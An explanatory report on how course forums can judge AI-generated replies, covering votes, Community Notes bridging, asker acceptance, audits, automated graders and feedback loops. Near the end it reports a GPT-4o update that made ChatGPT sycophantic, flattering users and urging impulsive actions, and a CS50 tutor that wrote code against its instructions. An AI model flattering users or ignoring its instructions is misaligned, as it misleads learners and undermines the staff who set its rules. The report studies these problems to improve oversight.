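Even unbiased votes are of little use if there are hardly any, and most learners do not take part in course forums. In one online course at Vanderbilt University, only 942 of 23,313 active students (4 percent) ever posted on the forum, according to figures reproduced on downes.ca. In three others, the shares were 6, 9 and 22 percent, and the course with 22 percent included participation in its completion criteria. Voting takes less effort than posting, so more people may vote, but a small class still has few potential voters.

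If 15 learners read each AI reply, as in the earlier example of a forum with ten replies a day, and each has a 10 percent chance of voting, about 21 percent of replies will get no votes, 61 percent will get one or two, and only 18 percent will get three or more. A reply with one upvote has a Wilson bound of 0.21, and one more person's upvote raises it to 0.34.

*Bayesian Average Ratings* (Miller, 2012) describes another method for items with few ratings. A Bayesian average draws on what is already known about similar items, in the simplest version by adding some imaginary votes to every total. If 80 percent of votes on past AI replies were positive, a course could start each new reply with four upvotes and one downvote. One real downvote would then lower its approval from 80 to 67 percent instead of to zero. This keeps a single vote from reordering the page, but it can't show whether a reply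 with no real votes is right, because every such reply would start at 80 percent.

In a small course, staff shouldn't hold a lack of votes against a reply or give much weight to one or two upvotes. A downvote or a comment reporting an error may be more useful. A learner who ran the code and got an error message has better evidence than ten who liked the explanation, and staff can act on that report without waiting for a majority.

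### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A forum can also give more weight to agreement between people who often vote differently. The social network X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain how the system works. It has no list of who belongs to which camp. Instead, an algorithm looks for patterns in past ratings and gives each rater a number that represents their viewpoint, which in practice closely follows left and right in politics. In simplified form, it explains each rating like this:

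```
rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness
         + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)
```

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term accounts for most of the approval, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. The last term can't account for approval from both sides, so that approval raises the score.

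In a hypothetical example, 90 raters lean one way and 10 lean the other. All of the 90 and none of the 10 approve of the first note, giving it 90 percent approval overall. The second note has 70 percent approval on each side (63 of the 90 and 7 of the 10). An ordinary vote would put the first note on top, but this method ranks the second higher.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes while only people rate them. X opened the system to AI writers in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes rated helpful each day has since risen by 86 percent. The researchers work for SpaceXAI, which runs the system and built its largest AI writer. In June 2026, that writer produced 52 percent of the notes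 rated helpful while using 22 percent of the ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had notes only from AI and 30 percent had notes only from people.

The system also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on its hit rate. This is the number of its recent notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may submit 500. Courses could base a similar limit on staff decisions instead of votes, and let the AI answer fewer questions on topics where facilitators often reject its replies.

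Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using over 108,000 ratings. The raters could see which notes came from AI. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. The tags raters chose from a list suggest that they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

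Yet 13 percent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly but significantly higher. On course forums the AI usually answers first, so a similar timing effect would favour it.

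These results still measure approval, though some evidence suggests that approved notes also tend to be true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Those notes were written before AI writers joined, on a subject with many authoritative sources. The AI writers are more strongly optimized for raters' approval, since the largest one uses models that SpaceXAI trained partly on past ratings.

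A typical course would struggle to copy this method. On X, a note needs about ten ratings before it has a realistic chance of helpful status. Li and Bakker's recalculation left about eight ratings per note, and only about 2 percent of notes reached helpful status. In a forum where most replies get one or two votes, almost none would qualify.

The method also removes only the biases that divide raters. Beginners who share a misconception about recursion will agree on a wrong explanation of it, whatever their politics, and the algorithm would treat their agreement as a sign of quality. A larger course could choose more useful groups itself, for example by counting the votes of learners who have passed the exercise's tests separately from the votes of those who are still stuck. An answer that only the stuck learners like may be clear but wrong, while one that only the successful learners like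 is probably right but hard to follow.

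## What it means when the asker accepts an answer

The asker is often the only person who can test an answer on the problem that prompted the question, for example by running a suggested fix in their own program. But askers post because they don't understand something, so they may be the readers least able to judge an explanation. Most forums display the same check mark whether the asker tested the answer or just found it convincing.

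### What happens after the click

According to Microsoft, only the asker can accept an answer on Microsoft Q&A, a public forum for users of its products, and someone else must have posted that answer. The accepted answer gets a label and a green frame, and moves directly below the question. The asker can later withdraw the acceptance, switch it to a better answer, or accept several. Microsoft warns that an accepted answer solved the asker's problem but "is not always the best or final answer".

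Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, and Discourse, a widely used forum program, have somewhat different rules:

| Platform | Who can accept | What the software then does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Q&A | The asker | Adds a label and a green frame, and moves the answer to the top |
| Stack Exchange | The asker, once the question is 15 minutes old | Adds a check mark and, on most sites, moves the answer to the top |
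| Discourse | The asker or staff | Quotes the answer under the question and, by default, closes the thread two days after the last reply |

The person who accepts an answer isn't always the asker. On MATLAB Answers, a forum for users of the mathematical software, some members can accept an answer for an asker after seven days. The member who reported this, in *When to accept an answer for someone*, complained that nobody had explained when to do it. Discourse has an optional setting that shows who marked the solution, and a course would need to turn it on before treating these marks as askers' opinions.

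### AI First Answers on Microsoft Q&A

When someone posts a question in English without an attachment, an AI reply appears within seconds as the first response, according to Microsoft. The asker can accept it if they are satisfied, or reject it with a reason and then delete it or have the AI write a new one. The asker can't tell the model what was missing, and gets only one new version, which they can accept or delete. Other members can still answer below the AI, and moderators can recommend or remove its reply.

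Askers on this forum can therefore delete the AI's replies, which only the instructor could do in the Lausanne calculus course. If they recognise a wrong reply, they can delete it before it misleads many readers, but they can also delete a correct reply that they didn't understand. As with endorsements by staff, the acceptance rate will be higher among the remaining replies than among all the AI's replies. Microsoft's help pages give no figures for how often askers accept the AI's replies or how often the accepted ones are right.

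The forum has stricter rules for members who use AI to write answers than for AI First Answers. Microsoft says these members must name the tool, check its output and list any sources, or moderators may delete the answer. Nobody has to check an AI First Answer before it appears, so the asker may be the first person to read it.

Some askers have complained that people no longer reply. In March, Webb (2026) wrote in *I ask a question > AI answers, not what I looking for* that it had been impossible to get a response since the AI arrived. Only the AI answered this complaint, within ten seconds, explaining that rejecting its reply would not bring a human one. The same month, Chuck V (2026), in *How do I get my question to post to the Community*, asked how to post a question to the community after the AI had answered it. Chuck V accepted the AI's reply to that question, although a volunteer moderator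 advised against accepting an AI response that doesn't answer the question.

These two people's experiences don't show whether the AI has reduced the number of human answers. Microsoft could get a rough idea by comparing questions with and without attachments, since the AI replies only to those without, but the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty.

### When the asker can test the answer

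The learner whose program counted one vowel in *banana* can easily test a fix. If she follows an AI reply and moves `count = 0` above the loop, she can rerun the program and check within a minute whether it prints 3 for *banana* and 2 for *robot*. Her acceptance is therefore good evidence that the change fixed the problem she had noticed.

Her acceptance is weaker evidence that the program is now correct. The program still counts only one vowel in *Oslo* because the capital O isn't in its list, and she will notice only if she tries a word with a capital vowel. Staff also can't learn much from her acceptance about whether the answer gave her the right kind of help, because she had asked for a hint and a complete solution would have passed her test too.

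Suppose a learner in a statistics course asks what it means that an experiment gave a p-value of 0.03, and the AI replies that there is a 3 percent chance that the treatment has no effect. This is a common mistake. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this extreme if the treatment has no effect, not the chance that the treatment has no effect. But the wrong version is shorter and seems to be what the learner wanted to know. He can't test the reply by running it, so he accepts it because it makes sense to him, and he may not discover the mistake until the exam.

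A commenter on a 2021 Stack Overflow announcement argued that askers with a technical problem can check whether a solution works, but those on Worldbuilding, a site for people who invent fictional settings, usually can't. The commenter saw accepting an answer on Worldbuilding as mostly a way to thank someone.

### Accepted answers that were unsafe or out of date

Code that passes the asker's test can still be insecure. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers with Java code for tasks such as encryption, and judged 239 of the 536 accepted ones (45 percent) insecure. Askers had accepted 38 percent of the secure answers and 37 percent of the insecure ones, so the check mark barely helped readers tell them apart.

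Many of the insecure answers were about encrypted connections. The asker's program refuses to connect because it can't verify the server's certificate, the digital document that proves the server's identity. The suggested code makes the program accept every certificate. The error message disappears and the asker is satisfied, but the program will now also connect to an impostor. The researchers found 32 answers with nearly identical code that did this, and askers had accepted 13 of them. In 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger.

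The 45 percent is not an estimate for accepted answers in general, because security is a specialised field and the researchers examined only code that appeared more than once on the site. Some answers also used methods that were not known to be broken at the time.

Good answers can become outdated in other fields too. For *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 52,177 answers that had a comment containing a word such as "deprecated" or "outdated". They checked a sample by hand and found that about three-quarters were obsolete. Accepted answers made up 44.1 percent of the full set.

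Fifty-eight percent of these warnings appeared within a day of the answer. Yet at most 31 percent of the accepted answers were edited afterwards, and the researchers found no asker who switched to accepting a different answer. Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?* acknowledges that askers might not change their choice when a better answer arrives. On a course forum, an AI reply that relies on last year's syllabus could likewise stay accepted.

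### Which answers askers choose

Askers on Stack Exchange rely even more than voters on an answer's position and its share of the thread's words, according to Burghardt and colleagues. They suggest that askers are less able to recognise the correct answer than voters, who must earn some reputation on the site before they can vote. They also found only a weak correlation, of 0.1 to 0.2, between an answer's score and whether the asker accepted it. In one set of Stack Overflow questions, the accepted answer was the longest 63 percent of the time, according to *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026). Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, compared with 754 for the others. Length may therefore help AI replies with askers as well as voters.

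In *Which Answer is Best?*, Jenders, Krestel and Naumann (2016) studied accepted answers on openHPI, a German platform for open online computing courses. The platform began letting askers accept answers in 2014, and by December 2015 they had done so for 835 questions. Of these, 419 had only one answer, and the other 416 had about 3.4 on average.

The researchers trained several programs to predict which answer the asker had accepted. The best, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, picked the accepted answer in 396 of the 416 threads with several answers, or 95 percent. Always choosing the first answer would have matched the asker's choice in 46 percent of them.

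The most useful clues were how many answers had come earlier in the thread and the answerer's record on the forum, such as how many of their answers other askers had accepted. The wording of the answer mattered less. The 95 percent is the program's accuracy in predicting which answers askers accepted, and nobody checked whether those answers were correct. These clues would be less useful for AI replies, because the AI writes all of them and always posts first.

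The three best programs all failed on the same ten threads, and in six of these the asker couldn't get some code to run. Perhaps these askers accepted the fix that worked, regardless of who had posted it. If so, their acceptances were harder to predict because they were better evidence that an answer worked.

Jenders and colleagues suspect that some askers accepted a lone answer only because nothing better was available. This is a particular concern with an AI reply, which may be the only answer for hours. The researchers suggest letting askers say that no answer so far is good enough.

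Most openHPI askers never accepted an answer. In *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, Abdelaziz (2026) found that newcomers were especially unlikely to accept one on a forum for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain. The acceptance rate was 19.8 percent for askers with fewer than 10 reputation points and 66.8 percent for those with at least 10,000. The share of answered questions on the forum with an accepted answer fell from 60 percent in 2016 to 35 percent in 2025. Many learners on a course forum are newcomers too, so staff can infer little when an asker doesn't accept an answer.

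### How an acceptance can end scrutiny

According to Jenders and colleagues, accepted answers let staff give those threads lower priority and spend more time on the rest. This makes sense when staff can't read everything, but it can also mean that no staff member ever reads a wrong AI reply that the asker accepted.

Suppose the statistics learner asked his question on a Discourse forum with the default closing time. The AI replies on Monday morning, and he accepts the reply two minutes later. The software quotes the reply under his question and lists the thread as solved. A teaching assistant who filters for unsolved threads won't see it. If the forum is set to put solved threads first in search results, classmates who look up p-values will be more likely to find the thread. If nobody posts again, the thread closes on Wednesday morning, so a classmate who hears the right definition in Thursday's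 lecture can't reply with a correction.

Accepting an answer may also discourage people from looking at the thread while it is still open. Stack Exchange warns askers that a question with an accepted answer is less likely to get further attention, and accepting an answer there also tends to bring it more votes.

Staff can still find errors efficiently by giving accepted threads lower priority. Suppose a course publishes 100 AI replies, ten of them wrong, and askers accept 60, including five of the wrong ones. Staff have time to read 40. If they read the 40 unaccepted replies, they will see five wrong ones, compared with about four if they choose at random. But they will never see the other five, which will stay marked as accepted. If staff instead read 30 unaccepted replies and ten accepted ones, they will see between four and five wrong replies on average, and will gradually learn how often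 askers accept bad answers.

Some companies' support forums go further and show an AI answer to other members only if the asker accepts it. The forum of the budgeting app Simplifi works this way, according to Simplifi's *Getting the Most Out of AI Suggested Answers in Our Community*. The security company Mimecast has a similar system, which offers the asker up to three AI suggestions once a question has gone unanswered for more than two hours. This keeps replies that didn't help the asker off the public page. In a course, though, the learner who asked the question would decide whether to publish a reply, and classmates couldn't object to it until it was published.

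### Why Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers

Stack Overflow used to keep the accepted answer at the top of the page, even when other answers had more votes. In 2021, it tested a change on questions where the accepted answer did not have the highest score. Half the users saw the accepted answer first, and the other half saw the highest-scored answer first.

Users copied from the top answer 6.9 percent of the time when it was the accepted one and 11.2 percent when it was the highest-scored one. Position alone can't explain the difference, because both rates are for answers in the top position, though users could also see the scores. The rate of copying from the accepted answer fell to 3.9 percent when it was no longer at the top. The test doesn't show that the highest-scored answers were more often correct, because copying shows which answers readers wanted to use, and some of the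 insecure Java code was popular too.

The company made the change permanent in September 2021. Accepted answers kept their check mark, but the site now sorted answers by score. The company let the communities on its other sites decide for themselves. Those on Mathematics, Physics and Biology chose to stop pinning accepted answers, while Puzzling kept the pin. Puzzling is a special case because the person who posts a puzzle often knows the solution, so they can judge the answers better than anyone else.

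### Keeping accepted answers under review

Courses can make askers wait before they accept an answer. Stack Exchange's 15-minute wait would give a learner time to run the code in an AI reply that arrived within seconds. Stack Exchange also advises askers who aren't entirely satisfied to wait 24 to 48 hours for a better answer. Some askers never return after a long wait, but a reminder can help. Discourse shows one to askers whose threads are at least seven days old and have replies but no solution. For homework questions, a reminder the next day would be more useful. Waiting helps the statistics learner less, because they can't test the explanation unless someone else questions it.

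A course can also keep an accepted thread in the staff's queue with a "needs review" mark. An add-on described in Higher Logic Vanilla's *Resolved Discussions* works much like this. Every discussion starts as unresolved, and only staff can mark it resolved. It becomes unresolved again if anyone outside the staff comments, so a late objection brings the thread back to their attention, but so does a comment saying "thanks". Staff who are short of time could review accepted replies to conceptual questions before fixes that the learner has tested.

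The clearest remedy is to mark "solved my problem" and "checked by staff" separately. Gradual, which makes software for online communities, lets moderators add an official approval badge to an accepted answer. Amazon's re:Post likewise separates the asker's acceptance from an expert's review. Microsoft says that moderators on Microsoft Q&A can recommend an answer whether or not the asker has accepted it, and that the label shows when both have approved it.

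A moderator's recommendation on Microsoft Q&A doesn't always mean that the moderator has checked the answer. Moderators may recommend an answer they know from experience to be valid, but they may also recommend one that has received five helpful votes after several days, or that two users have confirmed after 72 hours. A course should add the "checked by staff" mark and remove the thread from the review queue only when a facilitator has verified the answer. If the facilitator finds that an accepted reply is wrong, the forum should let them remove the learner's mark and notify the learner of the correction, since few askers are likely to come back and change it themselves.

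## Combining the signals, auditing them and feeding them back

On a typical course forum, facilitators read some of the AI replies, askers accept some, readers upvote a few, and many replies get no mark. How well these marks protect learners from wrong replies depends on how often people check the replies, how often they judge them correctly, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### One thousand replies

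In an invented example, a course publishes 1,000 AI replies in a semester, and 100 of them are wrong. Facilitators have time to read 600, picked at random, so they see 60 wrong replies and 540 right ones. Their catch rate is 80 percent, so they recognise and delete 48 of the wrong replies. They endorse everything else they read.

| Visible replies | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
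| Endorsed | 552 | 12 | 2.2% |
| Unreviewed | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |

Review has removed 48 percent of the errors (60 percent coverage × 80 percent catch rate) and lowered the forum's error rate from 10 to 5.5 percent. The 5.5 percent is an average of endorsed replies, which are wrong one time in 46, and unreviewed replies, which are still wrong one time in ten. Learners can take this difference into account only if the forum clearly shows which replies are endorsed.

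Suppose the facilitators instead rush through all 1,000 replies, and their catch rate drops to 50 percent. They delete 50 wrong replies rather than 48, so the forum's error rate barely changes, at 5.3 percent. But every remaining reply has an endorsement, and an endorsed reply is more than twice as likely to be wrong as before.

Real facilitators are less systematic than this. They choose which threads to open, delete some correct replies (as the instructor in Lausanne did), and leave others unendorsed.

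### What an acceptance adds

Suppose that askers accept 70 percent of right replies and 50 percent of wrong ones. They then accept 252 right replies and 20 wrong ones out of the 400 unreviewed replies. The error rate is 7.4 percent among the accepted replies (20 of 272) and 15.6 percent among the others (20 of 128). An accepted reply is still more than three times as likely to be wrong as an endorsed reply.

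A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a signal as a single number. It is the share of right replies that have the signal divided by the share of wrong replies that have it, so for an acceptance it is 70 / 50, or 1.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the signal carries no information. With 360 right replies and 40 wrong ones, the odds that an unreviewed reply is right are 9 to 1, and the ratio updates them:

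```
odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio
```

An accepted reply has odds of 12.6 to 1 (9 × 1.4) of being right, an error rate of 7.4 percent. If a reply is not accepted, the ratio is 0.6 (30 / 50) and the odds fall to 5.4 to 1. An endorsement is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 5, because facilitators endorse all the right replies they read and 20 percent of the wrong ones.

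Doctors use the same method to interpret laboratory tests. According to *Likelihood ratios*, a guide to their clinical use, the ratios do not depend on how common a disease is. Even so, it would be risky for a course to measure its ratios once and keep using them as models improve, because the errors that remain in better models are probably subtler. If askers accept 65 percent of these subtler errors, the ratio for an acceptance falls from 1.4 to less than 1.1.

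### Signals that share a cause

The same guide combines several test results by multiplying their ratios, so a reply with both an endorsement and an acceptance has odds of 63 to 1 (9 × 5 × 1.4) of being right, or an error rate of 1.6 percent. The multiplication works only if the signals are conditionally independent. Among wrong replies, askers must be equally likely to accept those the facilitator endorsed and those the facilitator didn't, and the same must hold among right replies.

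A wrong reply that misleads a facilitator is more likely to mislead the asker too. The 12 wrong replies that facilitators missed are probably the more convincing ones. If askers accept 70 percent of them, the same share as for right replies, an acceptance adds no information and the error rate among accepted replies stays at 2.2 percent. If askers accept 90 percent of them and still 70 percent of right replies, the error rate rises to 2.8 percent, which makes an acceptance a slightly bad sign. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this pattern in medicine. When two tests agree more often than chance would predict, the second is less likely to detect the disease in people whom the first one missed.

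One mark can also cause another. An asker who sees the facilitator's endorsement before accepting a reply may simply be trusting the facilitator.

Upvotes make the problem worse because a reply can receive many of them. Suppose that one upvote has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten independent upvotes would have a combined ratio of 6.2, which is stronger than a facilitator's endorsement, and would cut an unreviewed reply's error rate from 10 to 1.8 percent. If all ten voters were responding to the same polished prose, their votes would count for little more than one, and the error rate would be about 8.5 percent. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains that repeating a weak test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis only if the repetitions remain conditionally independent.

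Instead of multiplying, a course can have an expert check a random sample of the replies that have both marks. The share that are wrong is a direct estimate of the error rate for that combination.

### How much an audit can establish

In an audit, an expert checks a random sample of replies to estimate the error rate. If 5 replies out of 100 are wrong, the best estimate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 11 percent. On the invented forum, that range runs from about 20 wrong replies to more than 100. If the expert checks 400 replies and finds 20 wrong, the interval narrows to between 3.3 and 7.6 percent, so checking four times as many replies roughly halves the width of the interval.

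Even if all 100 replies in a random sample are right, the true error rate could be about 3 percent. At that rate, each reply has a 97 percent chance of being right, so the chance that all 100 are right is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a sample without errors is 3 divided by the number of replies, or 1 percent for a sample of 300.

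It also helps to sample the endorsed and unreviewed replies separately. Suppose that the expert checks 50 of each, and finds one error among the endorsed replies and five among the unreviewed ones. The estimated error rates are 2 and 10 percent. The course then has to weight them by the size of each group to get the rate for the whole forum:

```
(552 × 2% + 400 × 10%) / 952 = 5.4%
```

The endorsed sample also provides an estimate of the facilitators' catch rate. If 2 percent of the 552 endorsed replies are wrong, the facilitators missed about 11 errors and caught 48, a catch rate of about 81 percent. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error in 50 replies. The error rate could plausibly be between 0.4 and 10.5 percent, so the facilitators may have missed from 2 to 58 errors, and their catch rate could be anywhere from 45 to 96 percent.

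Auditors miss errors too. An expert who recognises only 80 percent of them will report an error rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 6.25 percent. The expert should therefore have time to run code and look up dates, and should not see the marks on a reply before judging it. Including some deleted replies can also show whether facilitators are removing correct ones.

### Why flagged replies give the wrong error rate

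Facilitators in a busy course may check only the replies that learners flag. Suppose this happens in the invented course, where 10 percent of the 1,000 replies are wrong, and that learners flag 30 percent of the wrong replies and 5 percent of the right ones. The facilitators receive 75 flagged replies, of which 30 are wrong and 45 are right. They could report that 40 percent of the replies they checked were wrong, or that they found errors in 3 percent of all replies, but neither figure is close to the true error rate.

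The course would also overestimate how many errors learners catch. It knows only about the errors they flagged, so they seem to have caught every error, although they missed 70 of the 100. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that confirms the diagnosis only in patients with a positive test overestimates the share of cases the test detects and underestimates how well the test identifies healthy people.

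As one remedy, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests also checking a random sample of the negative results, large enough to include a fair number of missed cases. In the invented course, 70 of the 925 unflagged replies are wrong, so a random 100 would contain about seven or eight errors. If learners missed only ten errors, the same sample would contain about one, and the expert would have to check many more replies to learn much about the errors learners miss.

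### Where to spend review time

Random samples are good for measuring errors but slow for finding them. To prevent as much harm as possible, facilitators should start with the replies where a check is worth most:

```
priority = chance that the reply is wrong × likely readers × harm to each
```

If a reply about the exam date has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and 300 people read it, it would mislead six of them on average. A reply about an optional exercise with a 20 percent chance of being wrong and five readers would mislead one on average. Facilitators should check the exam reply first for this reason alone, and a missed exam also does more harm.

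A question's difficulty roughly indicates how likely an AI answer is to be wrong. The Lausanne model did best on questions of medium difficulty. It explained too much on easy ones, and on hard ones it often found the right topic but didn't go deep enough. Barghorn and colleagues suggest letting the system answer common questions and flag difficult ones for the instructor.

Some grading software already lets instructors account for both stakes and confidence. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) describes a tool that rates its confidence in each grade as high, medium or low. Instructors can leave homework entirely to the AI, while for exams they can accept the high-confidence grades and review the rest by hand.

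Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiLLER*, explain how such a score can work. Their system grades short exam answers at Stockholm University. It calculates how likely the model would be to write each permitted grade, then converts the results to probabilities:

```
p(grade) = exp(L(grade) / T) / sum of exp(L / T) over all permitted grades
```

Here *L* is the logarithm of the likelihood. The system predicts the grade with the highest probability and uses that probability as its confidence. Raising the temperature *T* makes the probabilities more even, which lowers the confidence. The researchers set *T* using answers that a teacher has already graded, so that grades with 80 percent confidence, for example, are right about 80 percent of the time.

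Of 180 answers from a data mining exam, the system sent the teacher the 29 with confidence below 50 percent. These included 9 of the 12 answers it had misgraded by two marks or more. With a threshold of 60 percent, it would have sent 53 answers, including 11 of the 12.

If routing worked equally well in the invented course, facilitators would see 75 wrong replies by reading 161, compared with 60 by reading 600 at random. A forum should expect a smaller benefit. Twelve large errors are a small sample, and the test used the other 796 graded answers from the same exam to train and calibrate the system. When the researchers took the temperature from earlier years' exams instead, the system was overconfident. An undertrained version also gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for them. Forum replies have no short list of permitted grades, so a course would need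 a model that predicts something else, such as whether a facilitator would approve the reply.

In the campus AI tutor described in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), the relevance score measures how well a passage matches the student's query, not the probability that the explanation is correct. A reply can misstate a highly relevant page, so a retrieval system's relevance score is not a substitute for human signals.

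If reviewers read only the model's low-confidence replies, they will miss its high-confidence errors, so they should spend some of their time on a random sample of the other replies.

### Letting another model do the grading

A second model can grade every reply cheaply. In Lausanne, Barghorn and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the 150 test replies for correctness, relevance and completeness. It agreed with the instructors 55.3 percent of the time on average, while the instructors agreed with each other about 80 percent of the time on the same criteria.

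The researchers consider the grader reasonably dependable on correctness because it rarely disagreed completely with the instructors. It marked 6.7 percent of the 150 replies incorrect when the instructors had found them fully correct, and did the reverse with 4 percent, or six replies. But the instructors had found only about 19 replies incorrect, so the grader marked roughly a third of those fully correct.

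The automated grader in the Dodona programming test usually came close to the expert's score, but it could compare each reply with a reference answer, which a new forum question doesn't have. Van Mullem and colleagues also measured this agreement on the same 100 answers they had used to refine the grader's instructions, which probably overstates it a little.

Another problem is that graders tend to share the mistakes of the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have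 given the same one, so it overrated models weaker than itself. The researchers advise checking each pairing of grader and model against answers known to be right.

Recent models still tend to share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested automated graders on 5,003 judgments that people had also made about texts such as chemistry answers and learners' essays. One grader, Jev, returns only probabilities for the permitted verdicts, while three others are language models that reason before giving a verdict. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

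Automated grading can therefore help staff decide what to read first, but a second model's approval is weak evidence that a reply is right.

### Turning staff judgments into better replies

Facilitators' judgments can also improve future replies. In *Improving AI in CS50*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with the private chat version of Harvard's CS50 Duck. The Duck had instructions not to write solutions, but 20 percent of its messages contained blocks of code. The share rose to 25 percent when the course switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so an audit from before the switch would have been out of date.

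The researchers took 50 questions that students had asked and produced two responses to each, one with the existing instructions and one with new instructions to ask more leading questions. Then 29 teaching fellows, as Harvard calls its teaching assistants, made 1,309 judgments about which response was better teaching:

| Type of question | Preferred existing instructions | Preferred new instructions | No difference |
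|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| Debugging | 53% | 46% | 2% |
| Error messages | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Introductory coding | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Concepts | 26% | 27% | 46% |

The fellows disagreed even about responses to the same question. One argued that students who receive code won't think critically at all, while another found the existing version more considerate when students are under stress. Fellows with at least two semesters of experience favored the new instructions more strongly, and preferred them even for debugging, by 52 to 46 percent. If a course uses one facilitator's edits to adjust its AI, the answers will therefore reproduce that person's view of teaching, which colleagues may not share.

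GPT-4 also judged the 50 pairs, and Liu and colleagues report that it agreed with people 82 percent of the time. The test was generous, because a verdict counted as agreement if it matched the developers' choice, the most popular choice among all the fellows, or the most popular among the experienced ones. Matching the fellows' most popular choice also means little when they are almost evenly split.

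For the next version, the researchers wrote 50 example conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on them. They also made a simpler version with only four examples in its instructions. In autumn 2024, 72 fellows at Harvard and Yale chatted with pairs of versions and made 480 comparisons. The fellows preferred each new version to the original about 60 percent of the time, but there were too few comparisons to tell which new version was better.

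That helps courses that can't fine-tune a model. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-serve customers on 6 January 2027, and will shut down GPT-4o mini, including fine-tuned versions, eight days later. A course can reuse four good examples with any new model, or fine-tune a model it runs on its own machines. The comparisons measured what staff preferred, and nobody tested whether students learned more.

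### Training on users' approval

Learners' votes and acceptances are attractive for training because they are far more plentiful than staff judgments. OpenAI had problems with this kind of feedback in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. One stage of training scores the model's responses with a weighted mix of reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.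 But OpenAI does not blame the clicks alone, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' reaction and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The users' approval was not independent evidence, because training had already pushed the model towards responses that users approve of. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

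A course that trained its model on acceptances would create a similar incentive, because making wrong replies more convincing could raise the acceptance rate more than correcting some of them. In the invented course, askers would accept 68 percent of the original 1,000 replies (70 percent of the 900 right ones and 50 percent of the 100 wrong ones). If training halved the number of errors, the acceptance rate would rise to 69 percent. If it fixed no errors but made wrong replies as convincing as right ones, the rate would rise to 70 percent.

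Negative feedback is safer to use. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a course can send those replies to a facilitator and train the AI on the corrected version.

### Old answers as new source material

Errors can also return through the forum archive, even if no model is trained on them. Qiao and colleagues report that when the Auckland instructor used AIDA to search old forum posts, some of the questions had no answer or an incorrect one. The instructor could leave those out, but in a system that selects sources automatically, an incorrect answer can enter the prompt without anyone checking it.

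At the end of the semester, the invented course has 952 AI replies in its archive, 52 of them wrong. If next year's system searches all of them, about one in 18 of its sources will be wrong. If it searches only the endorsed replies, one in 46 will be wrong, but it will also lose 360 correct replies that nobody reviewed. The audit can help staff decide whether including those correct replies justifies the additional errors.

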